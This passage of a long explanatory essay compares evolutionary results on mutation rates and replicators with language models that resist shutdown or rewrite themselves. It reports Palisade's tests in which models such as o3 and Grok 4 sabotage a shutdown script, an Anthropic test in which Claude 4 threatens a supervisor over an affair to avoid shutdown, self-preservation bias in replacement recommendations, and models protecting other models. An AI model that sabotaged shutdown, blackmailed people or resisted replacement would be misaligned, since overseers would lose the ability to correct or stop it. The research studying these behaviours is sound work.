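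Sniegowski's slides also list two rival explanations, chance and a direct benefit from the broken gene. A 1% disadvantage makes chance an unlikely explanation in a large population. *Mutational Spectrum Drives the Rise of Mutator Bacteria* cites theory and experiments that support hitchhiking. According to the paper, hitchhiking requires that substantially helpful mutations be available and that the bacteria not exchange genes, since an exchange could move the useful mutation into a cell with working repair.

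All four conditions for implicit consequentialism hold in the LTEE. Mutation rates vary, they affect how soon a cell's descendants improve, and the broken gene that raises the mutation rate persists because cells copy it. Selection acts on this effect only because the broken gene is in the same genome as the useful mutation. A mutator helps cause the improvement it spreads with, whereas the missing timeout on the invented server could spread alongside a faster sorting routine without helping to cause it.

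High mutation rates can spread by hitchhiking whether or not they benefit the population in the long run, and the evidence on whether they do is mixed. In *High mutation rates limit evolutionary adaptation in Escherichia coli*, Sprouffske, Aguilar-Rodríguez and colleagues (2018) engineered strains with four mutation rates, up to 100 times the normal one, and let them evolve for 3,000 generations. As the title states, high rates limited adaptation. *Divergent Evolution of Mutation Rates and Biases* cites earlier work in which engineered populations adapted faster than controls, but those bacteria had both high mutation rates and constant sexual recombination, so the mutation rate alone may not explain the faster adaptation.

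### How mutation rates fall again

As a population adapts, the remaining improvements become smaller, while the fitness disadvantage of being a mutator stays at 1%. In *Mutation rate dynamics in a bacterial population*, Wielgoss, Barrick and colleagues (2013) followed one LTEE population after mutators had taken it over. The mutation rate fell by about half independently in two lineages, which reduced the disadvantage from about 1% to about 0.5%.

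Neither lineage returned to the ancestral mutation rate, probably because a partial reduction is more beneficial while the population is still adapting. A cell that halves its rate avoids half the harm from mutations and still produces useful ones 50 times as often as the ancestor. Restoring the ancestral rate would avoid nearly all the harm, but the cell would lose almost all its useful mutations.

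Changing conditions can make the mutation rate rise and fall repeatedly. *Adaptive tuning of mutation rates allows fast response to lethal stress* reports that separate *E. coli* cultures became hypermutable as they adapted to high concentrations of ethanol. When the researchers held the ethanol constant, the rate dropped quickly. They sequenced the repair genes from before and after the drop and found that none of the original faults had reverted, so mutations elsewhere had probably compensated for them. The cultures had thus lost one protection against mutation through hitchhiking and gained another when fewer errors became an advantage.

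This fall is common but not universal. In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Asexual Hypermutators Adapting to a Novel Environment*, the mutation rates of lines that began as hypermutators converged on those of normal lines. But in *Low mutational load and high mutation rate variation in gut commensal bacteria*, Ramiro, Durão and colleagues (2020) found *E. coli* in the mouse gut with mutation rates up to 1,000 times the normal one. Lineages with as few as four mutations coexisted for over 1,000 generations with lineages that had more than 600. They estimate that a harmful mutation there reduces fitness by at most 0.01% per generation, so the pressure to protect the genome was very weak.

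### A gene that switches by mutating

Mutators raise the error rate across the whole genome. It is harder to explain how selection could make useful mutations in particular more likely, because selection acts on how cells do now, not on what they will need later. Wagner (2022) wrote that there was still little experimental evidence for second-order selection, the idea that selection can favour the ability to adapt. An earlier hint came from the LTEE. In *Evolvability, observed*, Akst reports that its most successful strains had the greatest potential for further adaptation.

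In *Experimental evolution of evolvability*, Barnett, Meister and Rainey (2025) created conditions in which the ability to evolve mattered. They used *Pseudomonas fluorescens*, a bacterium that can switch by mutation between two types. One produces cellulose and forms a mat on the surface of still liquid, and the other produces no cellulose. Each type creates conditions that favour the other. The mat gives the non-producers somewhere to live, and the non-producers use up the oxygen, which favours cells that can reach the surface.

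Barnett and colleagues ran a three-year experiment with four groups of eight lineages, each of which had to switch repeatedly between two cell types. A lineage that started in a glass vial as mat-formers had six days to produce non-producers, and one that started as non-producers had three days to produce mat-formers. The researchers then spread a sample on a plate, picked one colony of the required type and used it to start the next vial, where the lineage had to switch back. If the plate had no such colony, the lineage was extinct, and a randomly chosen surviving lineage replaced it.

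Two of the groups solved the problem with mutators, whose error rates across the genome were 300 and 350 times normal. A third group died out at the 48th switch. The fourth completed 80 switches with no increase in its general mutation rate. Barnett and colleagues identified 548 mutations in this group, spread over 84 genes, but one regulatory gene came to account for 59% of the switches. Most of the switches in that gene occurred when it gained or lost copies of a seven-letter sequence.

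Cells read genes in groups of three letters, so one extra copy of a seven-letter sequence changes how all the later letters are grouped and disables the gene. Losing the copy restores the gene. Gaining two more also restores it, because three extra copies add 21 letters, which make seven complete groups. Repeats also cause slips in copying, so a cell that has gained one copy is more likely to gain or lose another. With five extra copies, such mutations were more than 10,000 times as frequent in the gene as they were in the ancestor's version. As switching through the repeat became common, the share of lineages that went extinct at each switch fell from 26% to 10%.

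This evolved through many steps, each of which was immediately useful. Some mutations weakened the gene's protein, which turned the cell into a mat-former. Later mutations made the cell read the gene more often, which compensated for the weaker protein and turned the cell back. After a long series of such repairs, cells read the gene 30 times as often as the ancestor did. As a side effect, the repairs made the gene more likely to mutate, because frequent reading makes a gene more prone to copying errors.

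The outcome depended on how much time the lineages had. In the original experiment, lineages that had built up extra copies periodically went back to a single copy, because the vials held enough cells for a rare mutation to occur even without extra copies. Barnett and colleagues then started 32 lineages with one extra copy each, made the populations 30 times smaller and allowed only 24 hours per switch. Most lineages passed the first test by losing the extra copy, and all of these failed the second. The survivors had gained copies instead. After ten switches they averaged eight extra copies, and some had as many as 16.

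Selection for the first switch alone would have favoured the lineages that died the next day. The result required a second level of selection, which favoured success over several switches and which the experimenters created by replacing extinct lineages. Barnett and colleagues call the regime contrived and expect such strict conditions to be rare in nature, though disease-causing bacteria may face something similar when they must keep changing to escape an immune system. The genomes of such bacteria contain many genes with repeats of this kind.

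The alternating task was also essential. Because the obstacle came back every few days, selection favored a gene that mutates readily in the two directions the population needed.

### Programs that tolerate copying errors

Experiments with living cells leave many variables uncontrolled. Avida, a software system for studying evolution, avoids some of these by using small programs instead of cells. Each program copies its own instructions one at a time, with occasional errors, and its offspring replaces another program. The experimenter can set the error rate exactly and repeat a run as often as needed.

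In 2001, Claus Wilke, Chris Adami and three colleagues used such programs to test whether the fastest copier always wins. They evolved two populations from each of 40 ancestors, one at four times the mutation rate of the other. In 12 of the 40 pairs, the program that came to dominate at the low rate copied itself more than 1.5 times as fast as its counterpart. When the researchers made these 12 pairs compete at a range of mutation rates, the slower program won in every pair once the rate was high enough.

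Caltech, in its announcement of the experiment, calls this the survival of the flattest. As in Harris's model, an average mutation did more damage to the faster programs. A simplified calculation gives the turning point. Suppose a fast program makes 1.5 copies for every one that a slow program makes, but 80% of mutations ruin the fast program and only 40% ruin the slow one. With an average of *U* mutations per copy, the ratio of working copies is

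$$1.5 \times e^{-0.4U}.$$

The ratio falls from 1.23 at *U* = 0.5, where the fast program wins, to 0.67 at *U* = 2, where the slow program wins. The two programs are evenly matched when *U* is about 1. Wilke and Adami (2003) explain that a population can therefore raise its average fitness while its members copy themselves more slowly.

Selection protected these programs' function. The programs did not evolve better error correction, and the experimenters fixed the mutation rate. This is the same limited kind of self-preservation found in neural networks that gradient descent has led to flat solutions.

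### Selection for the rate that pays soonest

Clune, Misevic and colleagues (2008), in *Natural Selection Fails to Optimize Mutation Rates for Long-Term Adaptation on Rugged Fitness Landscapes*, let the mutation rate evolve in Avida. To find the best rate, they first evolved populations of 3,600 programs, each 100 instructions long, for about 15,000 generations at one of 15 fixed rates, with 50 runs at each rate. Each logical operation that a program evolved to perform doubled its execution speed. The best rate was about 4.6 mutations per program per generation.

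Clune and colleagues then allowed each program's mutation rate to change slightly when it reproduced. Populations that started below the best rate stayed at less than a hundredth of it. Populations that started above the best rate evolved downwards past it. On a logarithmic scale where each point is a factor of ten, populations held at the best rate finished with a fitness of 14.5. Those with evolving rates finished at 4.6 if they had started high and at 1.2 if they had started low.

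Clune and colleagues mixed programs that had the best mutation rate, 4.6, with otherwise identical programs that never mutated. The programs that never mutated won all 50 contests, each in fewer than 40 generations. In the fixed-rate runs, the rate of 4.6 gave the highest fitness only from about generation 230 onwards, some 190 generations after its carriers would have died out in the contests.

The same two pressures operate here and in the LTEE, even though mutators spread in the LTEE. An *E. coli* mutator makes perfect copies about 95% of the time. An Avida program with 4.6 mutations per generation does so about 1% of the time, so mutation does much more harm to its lineage before an improvement arises.

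The wait for a better design turned out to be decisive. In a simpler version of Avida, Clune and colleagues could control how many harmful changes a program had to pass through before it reached a better design. Selection found nearly the best mutation rate when there were few or no such changes, but the rate that evolved was orders of magnitude too low when there were more. They then pitted programs with the best rate for this environment, 0.24, against rivals with lower rates. In some contests, they removed the wait by starting one of the programs with the best rate at the better design.

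| Rival's mutation rate | Rival's wins in 250 contests, with a wait | Rival's wins in 250 contests, without a wait |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.06 | 24 | 0 |
| 0.12 | 12 | 1 |

The rivals won few contests even with a wait. But every change of environment brings another wait, and with it a chance for a lower mutation rate to spread. Each reduction makes the next wait longer, so the tendency against self-modification reinforces itself.

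Clune and colleagues think this explains why evolutionary algorithms that tune their own mutation rates have disappointed programmers. The algorithms worked on toy problems, which probably have few harmful intermediate steps, but did badly on complex ones. A high fixed rate will often do better on complex problems, though somebody has to find the right value.

### Replicators from random code

All these experiments began with something that could already reproduce. In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) instead began with a "soup" of 131,072 programs, each a random string of 64 bytes, and set no goal. Only ten of the 256 possible byte values are instructions. Some copy a byte from one place to another, and because a program's instructions and data share the same string, a running program can overwrite itself.

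In each round, the computer joined random pairs of programs end to end, ran each pair as one program, and separated the halves again. It neither added nor removed programs. In 40% of 1,000 runs, programs that copied themselves over their neighbours took over the population within 16,000 rounds. Selection needed no fitness function, because a program that overwrites others with itself becomes more common.

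Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that replicators arise mostly because programs modify themselves and each other. Replicators took over about as often when the researchers turned off random mutation, and in roughly 50% of runs when the pairings also followed a fixed pattern. The replicators had not been present from the start, since only 3 of 1,000 runs had a takeover within 128 rounds, compared with 22% of runs of that length when the researchers planted one handwritten replicator. A new replicator is fragile because half the time it is in the second half of the pair, where its partner's code may destroy it.

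Part of the same team has since revised this conclusion. The 2024 experiments detected replicators only once they had taken over. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, built a test for individual programs, which runs a program repeatedly against random partners and checks whether it still copies itself. They could then compare the soup with other ways of finding a first replicator:

| Where the programs come from | Programs tested per replicator found |
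|---|---|
| Interactions in the soup | 5,000,000 |
| Random bytes, all equally likely | 29,000,000 |
| Random bytes, half of them instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with the value 64 added to the instructions | 94,000 |

The value 64 helps because it lets a program start copying exactly one program-length away. The researchers chose it for that reason, so the result in the last row partly reflects their foresight. Plain random bytes did worse than the soup, but modestly changing which bytes were common was enough to find replicators without any interaction between programs. In some settings where programs changed gradually, replicators also appeared without interaction, about as quickly as in the soup.

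The takeover required programs to interact, because a replicator that arises in an isolated program has nothing to copy itself onto. When Knierim and colleagues blocked interactions that combined copied pieces beyond a certain complexity, replicators still appeared but did not spread. Replicators can therefore arise without copying between programs, but they need it to become common.

Some of the replicators evolved a kind of protection. In a version with one long string of code instead of separate programs, the computer started running at random positions, and a start in the middle of a replicator usually caused an error. The replicators that spread tended to have a long stretch of useless code in front of a short working part, which made a random start more likely to land somewhere harmless. The padding also meant fewer copies, and Agüera y Arcas and colleagues think its length was a compromise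 between avoiding errors and making more copies.

Whether replicators arise on their own depends on the programming language. In a version of the language Forth, a single byte can copy itself, and replicators took over almost every run within 1,000 rounds. In SUBLEQ, a language with only one instruction, the shortest replicator the researchers could write was 60 bytes long. When they planted one, replicators often took over, but none appeared on its own in billions of executions. A variant that allowed a 25-byte replicator gave the same result.

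### From populations to a single trained program

A neural network in ordinary training does not compete with others or leave offspring. Gradient descent normally does not favor parameters for making later improvement faster. In a population, by contrast, a mutator can spread because it stays linked to the beneficial mutations it helps produce. The bacterial results therefore do not show that training a single network will make it more inclined to change itself.

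Findings about evolving populations are more relevant when an outer process copies learners. In the population-based training that Krueger and colleagues used, a learner's parameters and learning rate stay together, as genes do in an asexual cell. If a learner with an unusually high learning rate finds a large improvement by chance, the outer loop will copy the improvement and the learning rate together, so the high rate can hitchhike. Developers who improve coding agents by evolutionary search create a similar population.

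Clune's results suggest the opposite should happen when the outer loop ranks learners before a useful change has had time to improve their performance. If it ranks them every ten steps but the improvement takes 200 steps to appear, the ranking will tend to favour learners that change little. A longer interval would favour different learners, just as Barnett's bacteria kept their extra copies only when they faced another test the next day. The developer chooses both what the outer loop counts as success and the period over which it counts, and the period matters as much as the measure.

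Hitchhiking also depends on population size. Mutators in the LTEE start at about 5 in 10,000 cells, so a culture of millions contains many of them. A developer who compares five versions of a model would find a variant that rare in about one comparison in 400. Hitchhiking could still occur if the developer deliberately varied the relevant setting, as population-based training does, but it would rarely happen by accident.

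Suppose a single program occasionally rewrites its own settings at random, and one of them controls how often it does so. Arthur's argument about persistence implies that this setting will usually be low, even without a population, because low values last longest. Clune and colleagues tried a similar arrangement in Avida, in which programs with low mutation rates also rarely changed those rates, and the rates again ended up too low. Selection also acted in those runs, so they do not show how much persistence contributed. Running a single program that rewrites itself, with nothing ranking or copying it, would show the effect of persistence alone.

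## Language models and coding agents that edit themselves

Unlike bacteria and the small programs in evolution experiments, large language models can reason about their own code. A model can describe what a shutdown script does, predict that the script would end its work, and write a command that disables it. If it disables the script, it may have done so for the reason Omohundro gave, which would be explicit consequentialism. But developers train these models to continue human writing, follow instructions and finish tasks, and each kind of training could lead to the same act without any reasoning about survival.

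### Four explanations for one act

Suppose a model is working through a list of maths problems when its input shows that its computer is about to shut down, and the model disables the shutdown.

The model may have resisted shutdown because it predicted that shutdown would prevent a result it was aiming for. If that result is only a finished list, the model should accept shutdown once the list is done, but if it has a longer-term goal or values survival for its own sake, it should resist even then.

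A model that resists shutdown may be imitating human writing, which contains many people who fight for their lives and many fictional computers that refuse to be switched off. If so, it should resist more when its situation resembles those stories, whether or not survival would help it do anything.

Another possibility is that the model learned the behaviour as a habit in training. Developers use reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can grade, such as maths and coding problems, which strengthens whatever behaviour leads to a correct answer. If getting past obstacles helps, training will strengthen that too, and the model could then treat a shutdown script as another obstacle. This is Yudkowsky's implicit argument, with task completion as *Y* and persistence against obstacles as *X*.

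Finally, the model may have misinterpreted its instructions. If a user tells it to solve every problem and also to allow a shutdown halfway through, it can't do both and has to infer which instruction takes priority.

These explanations lead to different predictions:

| Explanation | Shutdown comes after the task | The user clearly puts shutdown first | The model learns it will never run again |
|---|---|---|---|
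| Reasoning towards finishing the task | Complies | Complies if obedience outweighs the task | Little change |
| Reasoning towards a long-term goal or survival | Resists | May still resist | Resists more |
| Imitation of text | Depends on the story | Depends on the story | Resists more |
| Habit of completing tasks | Complies | May resist, unless shutdown counts as success | Little change |
| Misread instruction | Complies | Complies | No change |

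The explanations can overlap. For example, reinforcement learning could give a model the habit of reasoning from ends to means whenever it has a task.

### Palisade's shutdown tests

Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, ran the best-known tests of whether AI models resist being shut down. In *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2025), each model had to solve a series of simple maths problems. Partway through, it received a message that its computer would shut down. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in 79 of the first 100 runs.

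The Palisade team then told the models to allow the shutdown. Three OpenAI models still sabotaged it in some runs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro always obeyed the instruction, while Grok 3 and two Claude 4 models never resisted, with or without it. Some people suggested that the OpenAI models were caught between two instructions, so the team stated which one took priority. Resistance fell, but codex-mini, an OpenAI coding model, still prevented shutdown in 47% of runs when told to allow it "even if you have not completed the task". Since that wording resolves the conflict, a simple misreading is a poor explanation of codex-mini's behaviour.

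One result suggests that survival had some influence on the models' resistance to shutdown. Every model the team tested resisted substantially more when the prompt included a warning that the computer held the only copy of the model, which would never run again. A mere habit of finishing maths problems would not produce this increase, though imitation would. The team notes that the warning is unrealistic and that the models probably treated it as fiction.

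The models' explanations reveal little about why they resisted shutdown. They often said they needed to complete the task, but some claimed they had been instructed to override the shutdown when they had been instructed to allow it. The models also resisted more often when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the developer's message than when it was in the user's, even though OpenAI trains its models to give developers' messages priority. The team could not explain this.

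Palisade later tested thirteen models. According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, the three most capable, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction from the user to comply reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of runs when the instruction added that it should comply even if this interfered with its task. Telling it that shutdown had priority over any other instruction reduced the rate to 2%.

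*Revisiting the shutdown problem* accepts that these results show resistance in some systems, but warns against generalising from one task in which nobody would come to harm, and notes that most of the resistance after the first instruction came from a single model. These are fair limits on claims about catastrophe, but the sharp differences between models are still useful evidence about what causes the behaviour. All thirteen models had presumably learned from a great deal of similar human text, so imitation of that text cannot by itself explain why one model resists and another does not.

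In a different test, reported in 2025, Anthropic gave Claude 4 access to fictional emails. From these it could infer that a supervisor planned to shut it down at five o'clock and was having an affair. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. Nobody had connected the two facts for it, so this looks more like means-end reasoning than a persistent attempt to finish a maths problem. But the scenario also resembles the plot of a thriller, so the model may have been imitating fiction. Schlatter and colleagues mention evidence against imitation from Anthropic's tests, in which models preserved themselves more often when their written reasoning treated the situation as real. However, models may behave better when their reasoning treats the situation as a test, so this finding does not rule out imitation.

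### The case for ambiguous instructions

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, by Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, re-examined Palisade's test with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model had to keep requesting maths problems and submit all its answers at the end. With the third problem, it learned that its next request would trigger a shutdown. Rajamanoharan and Nanda counted it as compliant only if it made that request immediately. They ran each version of the test 1,000 times:

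| Version of the test | Gemini complied |
|---|---|
| The instructions do not mention shutdown | 7% |
| The user says in advance that Gemini must allow shutdown | 84% |
| The user also says that shutdown comes first and explains how to comply | 100% |
| The same, but a newer model will replace Gemini, which will be wiped | 100% |
| Original instructions, but shutdown comes after the task | 100% |

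In the 93% of runs in which Gemini did not comply, it often tried to submit its answers early or save them rather than sabotage the shutdown. Palisade would not have counted this as resistance. This stricter definition of compliance also explains how Gemini could comply in all of Palisade's runs with an explicit instruction but in only 84% of such runs in this study.

The clearest result is the last one. Gemini resisted when shutdown would interrupt its work and complied when the work was done. o3 and o4-mini did the same in 500 runs each. A model that valued survival for its own sake, or had a goal that went beyond the maths problems, would have had as much reason to resist at the end as in the middle. (If Gemini resisted in 0.3% of such cases, 1,000 runs would still have about a 5% chance of showing none, so a rare tendency could have escaped notice.)

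The effect of the clearer instructions is harder to interpret because they changed two things. They told Gemini that shutdown mattered more than the problems, and that it should comply by continuing to request them. Rajamanoharan and Nanda had noticed that Gemini sometimes did nothing because it mistook that for the way to accept shutdown. But when Gemini resisted after the first warning, its written reasoning always mentioned the need to finish its task or avoid losing its progress. In 89% of those runs, the reasoning also raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. These runs therefore showed both some confusion about what the user wanted and reasoning from a goal to the means of achieving it.

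In the discussion below the post, a critic argued that the second element was the important one. The critic thought Gemini had recognised that shutdown would interfere with its goal, and that the clear instruction outweighed this reason to resist. An author of the analysis replied by distinguishing narrow instrumental convergence, in which a model resists shutdown because it would interrupt the present task, from general instrumental convergence, in which reinforcement learning has given the model a tendency to preserve itself whenever it has the choice. He thought narrow convergence and instruction-following explained everything in the test.

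The critic replied that this was all he had ever meant. If survival is useful for many tasks, a model that reasons this way about each of them will often preserve itself, without any separate drive to survive. This accurately describes Yudkowsky's explicit argument, which compares survival to a plane ticket. But the argument depends heavily on the model's goal. A model that receives one short task after another has no reason to care about being shut down between them. It would have a reason if the task lasted for months or if it also wanted to complete future tasks.

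Rajamanoharan and Nanda do not claim that their wording would work everywhere. In their version of the test, Palisade's clarified prompts worked less well than their own. They conclude that the test is too sensitive to wording to reveal a mild preference for survival, and that it is clearer evidence of a risk of accidents than of models pursuing their own aims.

### Treating shutdown as part of the task

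A commenter on Palisade's post tried a more specific test of the habit explanation. He suspected that the OpenAI models behaved as though they were still in training and a hidden program would grade their answers. If so, an instruction should work best when it describes how to earn points. He rewrote the prompt to say that the model would score points for solving problems, but that after a shutdown notice it would score points only if the shutdown took place.

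o3 then avoided shutdown in none of 100 runs, o4-mini in none of 200 and codex-mini in one of 100. He added a line much like Palisade's warning that the model would never run again. The total rose from one run in 400 to four, an increase that chance could easily produce. He concluded that the models had an instinct for completing tasks rather than one for surviving. An animal that stops trying to survive whenever its current job requires it to die does not have much of a survival instinct.

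His result fits the habit explanation best, but only o3 provides a fresh test, because he had adjusted the prompt while testing it on o4-mini and codex-mini. He had also clarified how to submit answers and removed an inconsistent use of the word "task", and either change could have affected the result by preventing misunderstandings. In the original test, codex-mini had often looked through the files as if someone had asked it to repair them.

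It is also unclear what the habit consists of. Another commenter suggested that the model might really believe a grader is watching, might act as if one were without believing it, or might enjoy a clever technical problem too much to leave it alone. Only some of these possibilities involve predicting consequences. A model that resists because it predicts a lower grade is an explicit consequentialist with a short horizon, while one that has learned to push past obstacles is closer to the grid agents, which pressed the button without reasoning about its effects.

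### Comparing models with different training

If the habit explanation is right, reinforcement learning on gradable tasks will make a model more likely to resist. Comparing models that share a starting point but differ in later training would test this.

Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) made such a comparison in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, but tested replacement rather than interruption. A model reads benchmark scores for an existing system and a slightly better replacement, then recommends whether to switch. The prompt gives the model the role of the existing system in one version and the role of the replacement in the other, with the same scores in both. The model counts as self-preserving if it recommends keeping the existing system in the first version and replacing it in the second. The researchers ran 1,000 scenarios on each of 23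 models.

Most models showed this pattern in more than 40% of scenarios, but rates ranged from 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7% for a version of Grok 4. They did not rise steadily with capability or with newer releases. GPT-5.1 scored 20.3% and GPT-5.2 scored 61.3%. Models were most likely to favour themselves when the replacement was less than two percentage points better. They cited the cost of switching when they were in the role of the existing system, but dismissed it when they were in the role of the replacement.

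The training comparison used two versions of Qwen3-30B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, with the same base. The Instruct version answers directly. The Thinking version has had reinforcement learning that teaches it to reason at length before it answers. The researchers also added various sentences to the prompt:

| Added to the prompt | Instruct | Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 76.6% | 33.2% |
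| A competitor will also give an answer | 81.4% | 38.9% |
| The new system is a fine-tuned version of the old one | 67.9% | 16.7% |
| "This is an evaluation" | 78.7% | 19.7% |
| Put the company's interests before your own | 48.3% | 27.4% |
| Accept replacement | 32.1% | 3.2% |

Reinforcement learning was therefore associated with less self-preservation here. But the comparison does not isolate the effect of training, because the Thinking version also spends more time on each answer. Migliarini and colleagues also found that turning off the reasoning step in Qwen3-8B, a smaller model, raised its self-preservation rate from 41.6% to 85.6% without changing its parameters. That gap is about as large as the one between the two versions of the bigger model, so extra reasoning alone might explain both differences.

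Longer reasoning does not push models in one direction in every test. In Palisade's experiments, more of it made no noticeable difference to most models and more than doubled sabotage by o4-mini. Nor is a lower rate always good news. The Thinking version became less self-preserving when the prompt announced an evaluation, which raises the possibility that it had partly learned to give testers the answer they wanted. (Its rate varied by about 15 points between runs, so the smaller differences in the table may be noise.)

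A model could also score 100% on the replacement test by arguing for whichever side the prompt assigns it, as a barrister does for whichever client hires her, without caring about the outcome. The prompt gives the model a role, and much human writing consists of people defending their own position. Role-play would explain why a single sentence in the prompt had a large effect, but not why the models' answers as the replacement usually agreed with their answers as a neutral judge. Most of the inconsistency came from answers given as the existing system, which favoured keeping it.

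Claude Sonnet 4.5's low rate is hard to interpret for a different reason. In a second test with real benchmark results, the model accepted replacement by nearly every rival, including some with worse scores, so it may have been deferring to any rival rather than weighing the evidence.

*Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) provides more direct evidence that imitation can be enough to produce self-preserving behavior. The researchers fine-tuned models on short exchanges in which an assistant explained why its continued operation mattered. For example, when asked if it was alive, the assistant answered that it was not alive biologically but that a shutdown would lose accumulated context and unfinished work. Another model then held 36 longer conversations of up to eight turns with the trained models, and a judge scored the transcripts for self-preserving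 reasoning and actions.

Models trained on answers that expressed a personal stake in survival showed the strongest self-preservation, stronger than models trained on versions that recommended continued operation only on practical grounds. In a transcript that scored 8 out of 10, the model clearly argued for its survival but did not refuse or deceive. These models were not rewarded for surviving and had no task that shutdown would interrupt. Imitating examples was enough to produce the arguments, though the study does not show that ordinary training data has the same effect.

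Imitation may also explain why some models protect each other. Fortune (2026) reports on research at the University of California in which models acted to preserve other models. The researchers suggest that the models may be repeating a human pattern of protecting loved ones and even strangers. They also mention a general aversion to harming other agents as a possible explanation. Neither explanation requires a model to value its own survival, and a habit of completing tasks would not obviously lead models to protect each other.

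### Imitators, personas and planners

The broader disagreement is about what kind of thing a language model is. Byrnes argues in *Foom & Doom 2* that when a language model does something skilful, 99% of the explanation is that a human would do something similar in the same circumstances. A model first learns to predict human text, and its predictions directly become its behaviour. If people rarely turn from kind to treacherous when circumstances change, a model that learned from them will rarely do so either.

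He illustrates the 99% with invented numbers. A model with random parameters has a 10⁻⁵⁰ chance of writing a difficult proof. Learning to predict text raises the chance to 0.1%, training on human ratings raises it to 1%, and reinforcement learning on gradable problems raises it to 30%. Text prediction therefore multiplies the chance by 10⁴⁷, while the later stages together multiply it by only 300. Measured in doublings, text prediction accounts for about 156 of the 164, or 95%.

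That is a reasonable way to measure where an ability comes from, but it can mislead about behaviour. If the same percentages described how often a model disables a shutdown script, its operators would see the rate rise from one run in a thousand to nearly one in three, and would rightly attribute the rise to the later training. Human text may have made the act possible before reinforcement learning made it common, in which case both explanations are correct.

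Byrnes largely accepts this. His worry about training that rewards only results applies to reinforcement learning on gradable tasks, and he cites reports from heavy users that the newer reasoning models lie and cheat more. He also doubts that training on human ratings removes hidden bad motives. Raters cannot distinguish lasting kindness from kindness that would end at the first good opportunity, so their ratings favour both equally. In terms of the four conditions for implicit consequentialism, the difference does not affect the learning process. He wrote in 2025 that his estimate of 99% might no longer hold if developers scaled up reinforcement learning enough.

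Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has a related doubt about the classic argument. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity* (Kahn, 2026) describes his January 2026 essay, "The Adolescence of Technology", as a warning about AI's imminent risks. *On the Adolescence of Technology* quotes a passage in which Amodei rejects the assumption that AI models are "monomaniacally focused on a single, coherent, narrow goal". He writes that Anthropic's researchers have found them far more psychologically complex, with many humanlike motives and "personas" inherited from their training.

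The experiments support him to some extent. A single-minded planner would not change its mind about being replaced just because the prompt called its successor a fine-tuned version of itself, unless that made a difference to its goal. But a system with many motives can still reason about means, as people do when they buy plane tickets. The email test shows that a model with a complicated character can find an effective way to avoid shutdown. Self-preservation is also one of the motives a model could inherit from human writing.

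Yudkowsky agrees that at least the early language models were not planners. The blogger Scott Alexander asked him whether GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, had imitating text as its only goal. Yudkowsky replied that the model was probably far less consequentialist than a human. A blender, he explained, is good at blending apples but does not have that as a goal. If a blender spat out oranges, climbed off the counter, found its way to the apples and blended them, and did so again in other kitchens, one might suspect that it had a goal, because the sign of consequentialism is that a system reaches the same outcome from different starting points.

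By this standard, the shutdown tests suggest that Gemini was consequentialist about its task but not about its own existence. When its work was at risk, it tried several ways to save or submit its answers, which is some evidence that it was steering towards a finished task. But it accepted shutdown, and even the prospect of being wiped, once the work was done or the user had made the priority clear.

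Yudkowsky said something similar about AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which searches through future moves but is consequentialist only about Go. Its goal covers nothing that includes AlphaGo itself, so it will not try to improve itself. He added that GPT-2 was part of a larger system, the training process that produced it, which was "sort of consequentialist". He differs most from Byrnes and Amodei on this point. They infer what a model is likely to do from the human material it learned from, while he is more concerned with what the training process selects for, and expects that to matter more as the process becomes stronger.

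Alexander asked whether AI systems might come to accept a prohibition for its own sake, as most children do with stealing. He suggested that a young child considers both "never steal" and "don't steal if you'll get caught". A five-year-old is bad at hiding a theft, so both rules give the same result, and the child may settle on "never steal" and keep it. If the analogy held, developers could train a model to accept shutdown while it was still too weak to resist undetected, and the habit might last.

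Yudkowsky thought the analogy failed because children inherit a great deal of machinery for living with other people. Evolution built that machinery under conditions that no developer reproduces, so in his view a large network trained by gradient descent will not learn the same lesson from the same punishments. Byrnes's account offers a partial answer for language models, which can pick up the results of that machinery from human text without having it. It is unknown how far this answer holds. None of the shutdown tests shows whether a compliant model has learned to accept shutdown in general or only when somebody might be watching.

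### Coding agents that rewrite their own code

In the shutdown tests, a model changes its surroundings to keep running. Some newer systems change their own code because their designers ask them to. A coding agent consists of a language model and its scaffolding, the ordinary software that gives the model instructions, tools and a workflow. An agent that can edit software can therefore edit its own scaffolding.

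The idea goes back to the Gödel machine, which the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes it as a program that would rewrite its own code once it had proved that the change would raise its expected utility. That is explicit consequentialism in its purest form, and it never worked in practice because hardly any useful change to a program comes with such a proof. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a test. Their system makes a change, measures whether the new version codes better, and builds on the versions that do. It works as follows:

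1. The system starts an archive with a single agent, which can run commands and edit files.
2. An outer loop picks a parent from the archive. It favours agents with high scores and few working offspring, but any agent can be chosen.
3. The parent studies the logs of its own test results and proposes a new feature for itself.
4. The parent writes this feature into its own code, which produces a new agent.
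5. The outer loop tests the new agent on ten coding tasks, and on more if it does well.
6. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive. Otherwise, the outer loop discards it.

After 80 rounds over about two weeks, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a test based on real software problems, compared with 20% for the original. In a separate run on Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, the rate rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The language model inside the agents stayed the same, so the gains came from better scaffolding. For instance, later agents could view and replace a few lines at a time instead of whole files.

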